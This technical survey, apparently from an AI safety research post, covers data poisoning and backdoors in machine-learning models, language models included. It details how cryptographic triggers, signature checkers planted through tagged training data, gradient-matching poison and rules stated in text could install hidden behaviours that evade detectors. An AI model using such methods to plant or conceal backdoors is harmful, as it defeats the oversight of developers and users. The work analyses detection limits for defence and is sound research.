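A balanced distribution requires someone to supply the triggers. If triggers make up one in a billion ordinary inputs, the defender would have to collect about a billion inputs to see one. Kaneko presents labelled examples as part of the game and acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative triggers. Kaneko suggests that in practice they come from red teams or the analysis of past incidents, but if an attacker uses the trigger only once, there is no earlier incident to analyse.

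The estimator in the central question has the attacker's examples, but they aren't marked as poisoned. If 250 documents in a dataset of a billion are poisoned, an estimator that treats every document as harmless mislabels only one in four million, but it mislabels every document that contains a trigger. Kaneko extends part of the analysis to wrong labels. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the defender needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, which is about 1.6 times as many when 10% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong. This result assumes that the errors are random, but here they all fall on the triggers.

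An estimator that knows what behaviour to look for can easily label any input by running the finished model on it and checking whether the hostile reply appears. The work of doing this for every training prompt grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset. If the training sample contains triggers and the model has learned to respond to them, this search finds working triggers and faces no cryptographic obstacle. Labelling is much harder if the hidden behaviour is less recognisable than a fixed reply, as with a subtle flaw in computer code.

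Kaneko also tested a defender who starts without any triggers. In this test, a prompt was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. Some of the non-triggers contained up to k − 1 of the strings, so the model had to learn the full condition. Kaneko trained both sides on samples of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest sample that reduced the error to 5%. With correct labels, the median sample sizes for attacker and defender were equal or one step apart at every k. The steps are coarse, since each sample size is about three times the previous one.

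In the harder version, the defender used Piccolo, a published search method, to look for strings that make the backdoored model produce the hostile reply. The defender combined the suspicious prompts from this search with ordinary ones, labelled them all by running the model, and trained on the result. With one or two trigger strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, it needed samples about one step larger. With nine, some of the five runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

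This test comes closest to the central question, because the defender has to find the triggers before it can learn from them. Kaneko attributes the extra work to obtaining the examples, not to reconstructing the condition. If a model's behavior doesn't change until all ten strings are present, a defender that has found nine may be unable to tell that it is close. However, these conditions are simple to learn, and the defender knew the hidden reply from the start.

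### Recognising triggers and making them

An estimator that has the weights gains little from reconstruction in Kaneko's sense. The rule V′ can be any efficient program, and the backdoored model already is one. In the experiments, V′ is another language model with billions of parameters. If the estimator can recognise the hidden behaviour, it can evaluate the condition on any input by running the backdoored model, without training anything. It may still not know how to describe the condition in words or find an input that meets it.

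In one example from learning theory, someone can recognise triggers without being able to make new ones. De and colleagues study algorithms that receive random inputs satisfying an unknown function and must produce more of them. If the function is a 3-SAT formula, whose clauses each have three parts, it is easy to learn from such inputs. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million possible clauses. The learner starts with all of them and deletes every clause that any of the example inputs violates. The true clauses always survive, so the learned formula never accepts an input that the original would reject. With enough examples, it also accepts almost all the inputs that satisfy the original.

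But such a formula can describe a signed message together with every intermediate step in checking its signature. Each clause checks only one small step, so the formula is easy to learn. Anyone who could generate new satisfying inputs could forge signatures. So if secure signature schemes exist, no efficient algorithm can do this for all such formulas, even with many signed examples.

A backdoor of this kind would be consistent with Kaneko's premises. The attacker holds the private key and chooses P to contain inputs with valid signatures, labelled as triggers, and inputs with invalid signatures, labelled as ordinary. A training procedure that eliminates clauses would learn the condition, and the estimator could write it down in full. The estimator could also copy old triggers from the dataset, but only the attacker could sign new ones. An operator could then block every input with a valid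 signature. It is unclear whether gradient descent on a language model would learn such a formula, since it works very differently from clause elimination.

Triggers can also be easy to make but hard to recognise. Let N be the product of two large secret primes of a suitable kind, and call a number a trigger if its cube root modulo N is odd. Anyone can make a trigger by cubing an odd number smaller than N and taking the remainder after dividing by N. For N = 55, the cube of 7 is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13, so 13 is a trigger. But there is no known efficient way to decide whether a given number is a trigger without the primes. Kearns and Valiant use public-key ciphers in this way to prove that some functions are hard to learn. An eavesdropper can make as many labelled examples as she likes, so if she could learn the function from them, she could break the cipher. Xiao, in *Learning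 to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, similarly proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some classes have examples that are easy to learn to generate but hard to learn to label. By Kaneko's lemma, labels could not install the cube-root condition.

The theorem therefore settles reconstruction, one of the six estimator tasks, when the condition enters training only through the labels and the defender has labelled examples. The reconstructed rule can also flag inputs from P, with the same error rates. Kaneko states that the results do not cover detecting a backdoor, eliciting a single trigger or removing the behaviour. They also give no way to estimate the probability of a rare trigger.

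The argument assumes that the training inputs are drawn at random from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. This is the premise a real attacker can most easily break, because someone who publishes documents chooses the prompts as well as the replies. The dense condition shows how much this could matter. Take an input with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. Its label reveals whether the first secret number is at least 512, which is that number's first binary digit. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 reveals the other nine digits. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole key with 160 chosen inputs, whereas none of the four models learned the key from 10,000 random triggers.

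An estimator who noticed these inputs could also read the key from them. Queries like these would not break a pseudorandom function, but an attacker who has the key can choose inputs that depend on it, and such inputs can carry information that the labels do not. Kaneko's definition excludes training inputs optimized against the key, so the theorem does not rule out installing a trigger this way.

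## Data chosen with a secret key

An attacker with a key can choose training inputs that depend on it, such as the 160 queries that spell out the dense key digit by digit. The inputs could even contain a whole program, such as one that checks digital signatures. Some training algorithms, though not all, would make that program part of the model.

### Training that imitates another algorithm

Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it updates the weights after every example. If an algorithm learns a family of yes-or-no functions from random labelled examples in polynomial time, then there is a polynomial-size neural network, with specially chosen initial weights, that SGD trains to almost the same accuracy. The initial weights can be computed efficiently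 and do not depend on which function in the family the network has to learn.

The proof treats the network as a computer. Some parts carry out the steps of the imitated algorithm, and training must never change their weights. Other weights serve as memory, and training must change them in exactly the intended way.

Gradient descent can store a bit in a simplified memory whose output is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where each wᵢ is a memory cell that starts at zero and the fixed part of the network computes the values aᵢ. With squared error and a learning rate of ½, an example with the label y changes wᵢ by (y − output)·aᵢ. If the fixed part sets a₇ to 1 and every other aᵢ to 0, an example labelled 1 stores a 1 in cell 7 and leaves the other cells unchanged. The fixed part can keep its own weights from changing by using neurons whose response is flat around the inputs they receive, because the gradient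 there is zero.

The network updates only on examples it predicts incorrectly, so it would learn from a biased selection of examples. Abbe and Sandon correct this by adding random bits to each input. For instance, if the network uses one of these bits as its guess during training, it is wrong half the time, whatever the label is.

The imitation tolerates small errors in every weight at every step. For any fixed limit on the number of examples and the time spent on each, such as n³, a single network can learn whatever any algorithm within that limit can learn.

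Gradient descent on very large batches lacks this power. If it averages the gradient over all inputs and adds a little noise to each update, it cannot learn the parity functions from the previous section. For long enough inputs of n bits, this holds even with almost 2^(n/10) steps and a noise variance of only 2^(−n/10). SGD on single examples can learn these functions from a suitable starting point.

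### A signature checker in the training data

The theorem has a consequence for backdoors that Abbe and Sandon do not state. What follows is an inference from their proof. Consider a spam filter that learns according to three rules:

- It learns from ordinary emails in the usual way.
- If a training example begins with a certain tag, the filter stores the rest of the example as a piece of a program.
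- Before classifying an email, it runs the stored program on it. If the program outputs 1, the filter answers "not spam". Otherwise it classifies the email as usual.

This learner is efficient if the program's length and running time are limited, so some network trained by SGD can imitate it. The attacker generates a signature key pair, keeps the private key, and submits tagged examples containing the public key and signature-checking code. The trained filter then lets through every email with a valid signature.

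The theorem covers only random examples, so applying it to examples the attacker chooses relies on how the proof works, with the network imitating the learner one example at a time. The attacker also has to allow for examples that cause no update. If half of them are lost this way, submitting each piece of the program 20 times reduces the risk of losing that piece to about one in a million. A program that fits into 1,000 examples then takes 20,000 submissions, whether the filter trains on a million emails or a trillion.

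Kaneko's theorem does not rule this out, because the program gets into the weights through the tagged examples' inputs, not their labels, and these inputs look nothing like the emails on which the backdoor has to work.

An estimator can find the code and the public key in the data. As with the hash model, it can then delete the checker but cannot produce a trigger, which here would require forging a signature. A signature checker is more useful to the attacker than a single stored hash, because the attacker can use the private key to make any number of new triggers.

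Hiding the fact that anything was installed takes more. Suppose that many honest contributors submit obfuscated programs, perhaps because they don't want spammers to study their filtering rules. The attacker's program does an honest job but also approves any email in which a certain field contains a string x with G(x) = y, where G is the pseudorandom generator from the first section. Compare three programs, padded to the same size and obfuscated with iO:

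- The clean program has no extra check.
- The dud program has the check, with a y drawn at random. Almost certainly no x passes it, so iO makes the dud indistinguishable from the clean program.
- The backdoored program has the check with y = G(x₀), where only the attacker knows x₀. As in the first section, telling it apart from the dud would break the generator.

Therefore, no efficient estimator can distinguish the backdoored program from the clean one. The weights add no information, since anyone can compute them from the data and the seed. But this argument assumes that honest contributors also submit obfuscated programs. If they didn't, a single obfuscated program would be enough to raise suspicion. A cautious laboratory could also discard all such programs without knowing which is malicious, but it would lose the honest ones too.

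So if secure signatures exist, no theorem can guarantee that, for every efficient training algorithm, an efficient estimator can produce a trigger whenever a small share of poisoned data has installed one. If iO also exists, no theorem can guarantee detection for every training algorithm and every kind of clean data. The contrived algorithm from the first section, which copies marked documents into the weights, already shows this. Restricting the guarantee to neural networks trained by SGD is not enough, by Abbe and Sandon's theorem, because the contrived part can be in the architecture and the initial weights.

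A guarantee could instead require random initial weights, which would exclude the specially built network. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that a randomly initialized network cannot learn a function that is almost uncorrelated with the outputs of such networks. But the conjecture is about learning from random examples and does not cover inputs chosen with a key. The result on large batches has the same limitation, because it relies on the contributions of random examples cancelling out, and tagged examples could all push the same weight in the same direction.

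### Which weights poison can reach

Ordinary networks start from random weights and have no part built to receive tagged programs, but an ordinary architecture can still compute cryptographic functions. Kaneko cites a 2024 paper in which Draguns and colleagues compiled such functions into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. An attacker who knows weights like these might look for training data that would produce them.

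Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which weights an attacker can reach with a given amount of poison. They call the weights w reachable if the poison can cancel the pull of the clean data there:

g_clean(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the loss on clean and poisoned examples, and ε is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. For least-squares regression with unlimited inputs and labels, any ε above zero is enough to reach every w, because one example with an extreme label can produce a gradient of any size in any direction.

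In logistic regression, by contrast, which predicts the probability of a "yes", an example that w classifies very badly can pull the weights towards zero arbitrarily strongly. No example can push them outwards by more than about 0.28, measured as the inner product of w with the gradient. If the clean data pull w inwards with strength c, the attacker therefore needs ε to be at least c/0.28. For c = 0.028, that is one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. If the clean data push w outwards, any amount of poisoned data is enough.

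For neural networks, Lu and colleagues prove that an attack cannot work with less poison than a similar threshold, but they don't prove that it will work with more. They tested this with weights that lower a model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, directly editing the weights of an 18-layer network lowered its accuracy by 21.7 percentage points. They estimated the threshold for reaching those weights through data at 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones. Their attack lowered accuracy by 20.0 points with that much poison, and by 13.7 points with three poisoned images per 100 clean ones.

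The threshold gives no protection against hidden backdoors. It grows with the size of the gradient of the clean-data loss at the target weights. A backdoored model that behaves normally on clean data fits that data about as well as a clean model does, so the gradient is close to zero and the threshold is very low.

A model can contain a signature checker that never activates on clean data and whose inactive neurons receive no gradient. If the rest of the model fits the clean data perfectly, the average gradient is zero even without poison, so the weights count as reachable. But training from random weights would be very unlikely to produce a signature checker by chance. The definition identifies weights where training can settle, but an attacker also has to make training arrive at them.

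*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) applies the same bound to attacks that only have to change the model's answer to one chosen input. It also uses the gradient of the loss on that input to estimate how far the weights would have to move, without running an attack. This estimate is a better guide to how difficult a particular target is, but it still does not describe a path that training would follow.

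### Poison found by optimization

Some attackers treat the poisoned examples as variables in an optimization problem and search for the data that make the trained model behave as badly as possible, or in some chosen way. Testing each candidate dataset requires a complete training run, so trying candidates at random is impractical.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues made this search practical for neural networks in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). Their method trains the model, then undoes the updates one at a time to calculate how a small change to a poisoned example would have affected the final model. Undoing the updates recovers the earlier weights, so the method does not have to store them all. They tested it on spam filtering, malware detection and handwritten digits.

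In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compute gradients through training at a much larger scale. Their poison is an order of magnitude more effective than earlier attacks designed to lower accuracy.

The search works best for an attacker who can simulate the real run. Muñoz-González and colleagues also consider attackers who have only similar data or a substitute model, and who must rely on the poison carrying over to the real run. If a laboratory commits to its data before drawing the seed, every attacker must similarly rely on the poison carrying over, because none can simulate the exact run in advance.

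Gradient matching needs less simulation. The attacker trains their own model, calculates the gradient that would teach it the desired behaviour, and then searches for different examples that produce a gradient in nearly the same direction. Lu and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that retraining will arrive at the intended weights. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, gradient matching lowered accuracy by 6.0 points with three poisoned images per 100 clean ones, less than half the drop caused by their own method.

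Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, used gradient matching to teach language models secrets that never appear in the training data. They wanted to help publishers prove that somebody had trained a model on their texts. Each secret consists of a prompt of random tokens, 256 in the main tests, and a random response of one to ten tokens. They optimized token sequences so that their gradients would resemble the secret's, scattered these sequences through the training data, and trained a new model from different initial weights.

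A response token counted as learned if it was among the model's most likely predictions, with a cutoff of at most 20. A random token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. On a model with 360 million parameters, poisoning 0.003% of the training tokens gave a result that had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ of occurring by chance. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four secrets with five-token responses, the probability was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison also worked on models that differed in size from the one used to create it.

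An attacker does not need the seed to plant this backdoor, and an estimator that searches the data for the trigger will not find it. But the poison looks like gibberish, and an ordinary quality filter rated all of it as low quality. The poison also reveals part of the secret sequence. The example that Bouaziz and colleagues print repeats "fulfil" and "Hop Walter", which occur near the end of that sequence.

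An estimator that has isolated the poison could also try to reverse the search by looking for a prompt and a response whose gradient resembles the poison's. Bouaziz and colleagues do not show that this is hard or base the secrecy on a cryptographic assumption. The model also learns only one prompt, not a condition that would give the attacker new triggers.

### Programs and rules stated in text

With language models, an attacker may not have to calculate gradients, because these models can learn a behaviour from a description of it. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, with 300 paraphrases of each. According to one description, the Pangolin chatbot answers every question in German, but the data contained no such answers. When a prompt addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. Larger models were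 better at acting on the descriptions, including when they had to combine information from two documents.

Training a model on a description of a behaviour can also help it learn that behaviour faster from later examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) first trained GPT-4o on statements about a chatbot called Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with a vowel. When later trained on examples of this behaviour, the model took four rounds to reach an average of 50% such words, compared with seven for a model that had not seen the statements.

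The closest parallel to a tagged program comes from *Programming by Backprop* by Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025). They wrote short Python functions with invented names, built from loops, conditions and arithmetic. They trained a model first on the code of 100 functions with worked examples, then on the code of 100 others without examples. After this training, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters calculated the results of the second 100 functions with an average accuracy of 37%, without having their code in its prompt.

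The model learned about as much from a single piece of code as from 100 worked examples. It could also combine two functions it had learned separately, and it sometimes produced the right result without writing intermediate steps. It was still less reliable than when the prompt contained the code.

The worked examples serve the same purpose as the tag rule in the specially built network. They teach the model to turn code it reads during training into behaviour. Without them, the code of the new functions had little or no effect, even though models of this kind have seen plenty of code in pretraining. An attacker who only adds code to the data would therefore need the laboratory to supply suitable examples.

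A signature or hash check also tolerates much less error than these functions. SHA-256 processes each block of its input in 64 rounds, and one wrong bit makes the result wrong. A model that carried out each round correctly 90% of the time would get all 64 right in only about 0.1% of cases. So the experiments show that training can compile short programs from text into a model, though unreliably, but not that it can compile cryptography.

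Simple rules work far better. Hu and colleagues suggest that their agents learned more from prose than from imitated conversations because later training can overwrite the responses taught by conversations but leaves alone the supposed facts taught by prose. The agents also generalized the rule. After fine-tuning, the attack on the largest model worked about as well with file paths that weren't in the poison (92.0%) as with paths that were (92.2%).

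The new paths still contained the word "anthropic", so an estimator that read the documents could easily make similar paths itself. Hu and colleagues did not test triggers that combine several conditions, or behaviours that adapt to the situation instead of reproducing a fixed command.

### Triggers that the data never mention

Betley and colleagues (2025) call a backdoor inductive when the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, they fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot.

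A filter that examines documents one at a time could easily miss poison chosen with a secret key, because every example may look harmless. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes related experiments in which models identified a concept from many data points, though no single one was enough to identify it.

But inductive backdoors don't depend on a key. The model can connect 1984 with the malevolent robot because its pretraining data describe the films, and an estimator can use the same descriptions. It could list the subjects that the fine-tuning data suggest, ask a clean model what is associated with them, and test those associations as triggers. This could fail, since the list may be long and the decisive association obscure, but the difficulty is in thinking of the right association and searching for it. For the difficulty to be cryptographic, the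 attacker would need an association that the model can use but that no efficient search can find, and none of these experiments provides one.

Attackers cannot fully control such inferences either. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that models draw both correct and false generalizations from new facts through the same mechanism, the association of concepts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) examines a method that trains a model on undesirable examples under a prompt requesting the undesirable trait, so that the trait will appear only under that prompt. In some cases other prompts also triggered the trait, which the paper calls surprising backdoors. Measuring their strength would require subtracting the effect that the same prompts have on an untrained model.

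A backdoor is easier for a defender to find if the model also reacts to strings similar to the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers. One cited an RFC, a type of document that defines internet standards, and the model learned to react to many similar citations. With the other trigger, the model learned a pattern of several tokens and reacted only to close variants. The second backdoor had an average success rate of 79%, compared with 100% for the first, but a defender who tried related strings would be much less likely to find it.

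*Lilith* (2026) notes that the conditions under which backdoors spread to new triggers are still poorly understood. The spread of traits between subjects is more regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait inside and outside the subject they were trained on. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the results lie close to a straight line, and Qwen and Llama models of different sizes share nearly the same line. Once an estimator has detected a trait, it could use such a line to predict how far the trait will spread.

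### A condition that an agent can check with code

If an agent can run programs, its weights do not need to compute a hash. Suppose documents in the training data state that an assistant should take a certain action whenever the SHA-256 hash of a message equals a particular value. An agent that remembered this rule could run a standard hashing tool and compare the result exactly. If the documents contained a public key instead, the agent could check signatures in the same way, and the attacker could create new triggers at will.

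Researchers have demonstrated parts of this attack. Hu and colleagues' agents act on rules from their pretraining data, and language models can memorize strings that occur often. Bouaziz and colleagues found that including a secret directly in the data was the most effective way to teach it. But the agent would also have to recall a long value without error, decide to run the check without being asked, and act on the result. None of the experiments described here shows the whole sequence. Kaneko knew of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness through chosen inputs or an outside program. Kaneko's theorem does not rule out this attack, because the rule enters through text instead of labels and a separate tool runs the check.

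Such a backdoor would be easy to notice. An agent that hashed every message would leave a record of doing so. If it hashed only messages with some visible mark, an estimator could look for the mark. The rule would also appear in plain language in the training data, so the estimator could read it. As with the hash model, though, the estimator could not produce a matching message.

The estimator could still find out whether the model follows the rule, because it has the training algorithm and the seed. It would replace the hash value in the documents with the hash of a text it has chosen, repeat the training, and give that text to the new model. If the new model takes the forbidden action, the original very probably does so when given the attacker's text. For a signature rule, the estimator would substitute its own public key. Both experiments require the estimator to identify the rule in the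 data first, which an obfuscated program would prevent.

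## Whether poisoned data can pass for clean data

An attacker wants the poisoned dataset to look clean, so that an estimator has no suspicious rule to find in it. If no efficient test can tell poisoned datasets from clean ones, no efficient test can tell apart the models trained on them either.

### From hidden data to hidden models

A precise version of this question is a game in which a referee flips a coin. If it lands heads, the dataset D is clean. If it lands tails, the attacker draws a secret key and uses it to add a small share of poisoned data to D. The referee then trains a model W = Train(D, s) with seed s and gives D, s and W to the estimator, which has to guess whether D was poisoned.

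Suppose an efficient estimator labels 60% of poisoned cases and 50% of clean ones as "poisoned". Anyone could then test a dataset by drawing a seed, running Train, giving the dataset, seed and model to the estimator, and using its label as the result. This test is efficient because Train and the estimator are, and it separates the datasets by the same ten percentage points. So if the datasets are computationally indistinguishable, the models must be too. The argument assumes only that Train is public and efficient. If the attacker fitted the poison to a known seed, the argument requires the datasets to be indistinguishable even to tests that are given the seed.

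If no efficient test can distinguish poisoned data from clean data, retraining without certain documents or comparing gradients won't help, because these are also efficient computations on the same data. Searching for triggers won't help either. Suppose an efficient search finds an input that draws a hostile reply in 30% of poisoned models. Anyone can confirm the reply by running the model, so the search is itself a test, and it must succeed about equally often on clean models. An efficient search that finds no such inputs in clean models will almost never find any in poisoned ones.

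The attacker can have a working trigger even if the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one, because indistinguishability concerns only tests made without the attacker's key. With the key, the attacker can produce an input that gets a hostile reply from the poisoned model but would get a normal reply from a clean one.

The derivation doesn't rule out removal without detection, which Kaneko considers the natural response when a defender can't obtain representative triggers.

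### Triggers that stand in the data

A memorized trigger does not meet this standard. If the training data pairs a secret text x₀ with a recognisable hostile reply, the estimator finds the trigger by running the finished model on all N training inputs, as described earlier. Poison can therefore stay hidden only if its triggers never appear among the training inputs.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They claim that a polynomial-time test can detect every effective trigger attack with better-than-chance accuracy, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The test compares a suspect dataset with an earlier clean one from the same source. For each dataset, it determines which examples count as typical at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. If the two datasets are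 independent and the order of their examples doesn't matter, a new example should be typical of both at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. A clearly lower rate suggests poisoning.

Their definition of an attack explains the difference. The attacker applies the trigger to existing inputs and changes their labels, so the trigger appears in the data. The definition leaves out attackers who add new examples, such as by publishing web pages. It also can't cover poison that is computationally indistinguishable from clean data, since no polynomial-time test could detect it.

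In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to make poison that survived 11 data-level defences, including one that paraphrased every sample. But Kaneko stresses that poison can evade a list of detectors without being hard for every efficient algorithm to detect.

Poisoning is also somewhat harder to detect when poisoned documents are rare. Suppose a filter flags every poisoned document and 1% of the clean ones. In a billion documents it flags about 10 million, and that total varies by about 3,000 by chance, so 250 poisoned documents don't noticeably change it. However, the flagged list is a hundred times shorter than the dataset, and the estimator can look for patterns within it.

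### Corrupted samples and hidden directions

Learning theorists have long studied adversaries who corrupt data. In the malicious noise model, each training example has a small chance of falling under the control of an adversary, who may replace it with anything, and the learner must still be accurate on ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, point out that a backdoor attacker instead wants errors on inputs with the trigger and none elsewhere. A model with 99.9% accuracy on ordinary inputs could satisfy a malicious-noise guarantee and still fail on every input with the trigger.

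Robust statistics studies estimation when an adversary has corrupted a share ε of the samples, for instance estimating the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proves limits for statistical-query (SQ) algorithms. An SQ algorithm chooses functions and receives their averages over the distribution, to limited precision, instead of individual samples. Many standard methods, including spectral methods and local search, can be implemented this way. The limits depend on no unproved assumption, but they apply only to SQ algorithms.

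In the proofs, the data has a secret direction v. Along v, the points follow an unusual distribution A, and in every perpendicular direction they follow a normal one. The "Gaussian pancakes" from the random-features attack are an example. A could, for example, put a sixth of the points at −√3, two thirds at 0 and a sixth at √3. The averages of x, x², x³, x⁴ and x⁵ are then 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0, exactly as for the normal distribution. The first average to differ is that of x⁶, which is 9 instead of 15. In 1,000 dimensions there are 10¹⁸ sixth-degree products of coordinates to average, counting different orders separately, and a tester who doesn't know v doesn't know how to combine them. Projecting the points onto a random direction doesn't help, because the result is almost exactly normal.

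For a mixture of k thin layers of this type, on the order of k log n samples contain enough information to find the layers, but an SQ algorithm needs time n^Ω(k). *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, a 2019 survey, describes how the same bound applies to several estimation problems. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) extends the hardness results to sum-of-squares methods, and *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) extends them to tests that compare a polynomial with a threshold. These results do not establish cryptographic security, since SQ algorithms also fail on parity functions, which are easy to learn from individual examples.

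When the corrupted share ε is small, efficient algorithms can be only modestly less accurate than algorithms with unlimited time. With unlimited time, a statistician can estimate the mean with an error proportional to ε. Efficient SQ algorithms achieve ε√ln(1/ε), and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that they can't do substantially better. At 1% corruption, leaving out constants, the two errors are 0.01 and about 0.021. To reduce its error to order ε, an SQ algorithm needs time n raised to some constant times ln(1/ε)^(1/4). The factor ln(1/ε)^(1/4) is 1.46 at 1% corruption and only 1.93 at one in a million, so the bound exceeds every polynomial only if ε shrinks as n grows.

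It also assumes that the adversary can delete honest samples as well as add bad ones. The deletions and additions together make the low-degree averages look normal. Someone who publishes web pages can't delete other people's, and against an adversary who only adds samples, an efficient algorithm does reach an error proportional to ε. Other bounds survive this restriction:

| Estimation task | Unlimited time | Efficient SQ algorithms | Does the gap remain if the adversary only adds samples? |
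|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Error about ε | Error about ε√log(1/ε) | No |
| Covariance, to high accuracy | Error about ε | Error about ε·log(1/ε) | No |
| Covariance, within a factor of two | About n samples | Nearly n² samples | Yes |
| Mean with only k non-zero coordinates | About k log n samples | Nearly k² samples | Yes |

The third row relies on poisoned points that hide an unusually low variance in the honest data. Suppose the honest data have a variance of 0.4 along v. An adversary adds 1% of points in two clusters around −7.7 and 7.7, each with variance 1. The total variance along v is then 1, as in every other direction, and the average of x³ is still 0. A statistician who trusts these averages overestimates the honest variance by a factor of 2.5.

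In this example, though, the poison masks something odd about the clean data. An attacker on the web can't change the clean data and has to add a new structure without being noticed. The bounds prove that corruption can go undetected in some distributions, but not that web text is one of them.

### Planted structure and a backdoor built on it

The planted clique problem looks more like poisoning. If each pair among a million points is connected with probability one half, the largest clique, a group in which every point is connected to every other, almost certainly has fewer than 40 members. An attacker then picks 300 points, 0.03% of the total, and connects them all, which only adds connections. A defender with unlimited time could find this group, but known efficient methods work only when the group has at least roughly √n members, where n is the number of points, which is 1,000 members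 here.

Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) has a similar gap. A tester receives t samples with d coordinates each and must decide whether they are pure normal noise or noise with extra variance along a secret direction that involves only k coordinates. If the extra variance is well below k√(log d / t), no efficient test is known, and a hardness conjecture for planted clique supports the belief that none exists.

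Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, use sparse PCA to hide a backdoor, which they call Sparse Backdoor, in trained image classifiers. They edit the final layers of the network. Each column of such a layer's weights feeds one neuron, and they change selected columns as follows:

- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here w is the original column, η is random noise in every coordinate, s is the secret sparse direction, and ξ is a random strength. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes the network's internal representation of an image along s. The edited layers carry this signal through to the attacker's chosen class. Telling the two kinds of column apart is the sparse PCA problem.

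On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked in 93.5 to 99.6% of cases, depending on the architecture. Three published detectors separated backdoored models from the reference with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proof gives a weaker guarantee than cryptographic proofs usually do, because it shows only that the advantage of any efficient test tends to zero as the layers grow, perhaps slowly. At the tested sizes, a defender who knows nothing about backdoors could often detect them with a much simpler test, measuring accuracy on ordinary images. The backdoored ResNet-18 models averaged 78.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 86.8% for the reference. For the vision transformer, the gap was only 0.2 points.

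The attack also fails completely against the estimator in the central question, which reruns Train and finds that the weights don't match. In a data-only version, honest training would have to move the right columns along s, and it would have to do so for most seeds if the laboratory draws the seed last. Training would also have to supply the masking noise, because the attacker could no longer add it. Choudhary and colleagues can define their clean reference by adding noise to one good model, whereas a data-only proof would have to compare models trained on poisoned data with models trained on clean data. The direction would have to be hidden in the dataset as well as in the weights, because the estimator reads both.

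### Room for a backdoor, and filters that remove it

According to Manoj and Blum, whether a backdoor can fit into a model depends on the memorization capacity of the model's class. This is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which models in the class can give any labels while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly with probability one. If the capacity for the attacker's possible triggers is zero, no backdoor attack of the type they study can succeed. If it is at least one, an attack exists, and the number of poisoned examples it needs does not depend on the amount of clean data. This agrees with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues observed in language models.

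For linear classifiers with d coordinates, the capacity is at least d − s if the ordinary data occupy only s dimensions. The classifier in an earlier section with one unused coordinate is the simplest case. The capacity can also be zero, for example when the data fill a convex region around the origin, because any rotation of a dividing line through the origin then changes the answers to some ordinary inputs.

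A model can have spare capacity even if the data fill the whole space. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true answer switches once from "no" to "yes" as the input increases. A learner whose rules may switch up to 11 times can memorize at least five extra points, since reversing the answer at an isolated point takes two switches. A random input has zero probability of landing on one of these points.

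Capacity determines whether a model can learn a backdoor, but a defender may still be able to detect the poisoned data. Manoj and Blum assume that the defender knows which modifications an attacker might use as triggers and that none of them changes the correct label. The defender then trains a classifier to fit the training labels and keep the same answer under every such modification. For example, the classifier must still label a spam message "spam" when someone adds an invisible character, but the poisoned data labels spam containing that character "not spam". No classifier can fit both labels and keep the same answer, so some error remains, and the defender rejects the dataset. If the error vanishes, the classifier resists the backdoor.

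A dataset with enough poison of this kind therefore can't pass for clean unless the robust training is infeasible. But the method assumes that some classifier labels all the clean data correctly. If 1% of the clean data is mislabeled, 250 poisoned examples in a billion won't noticeably increase the error.

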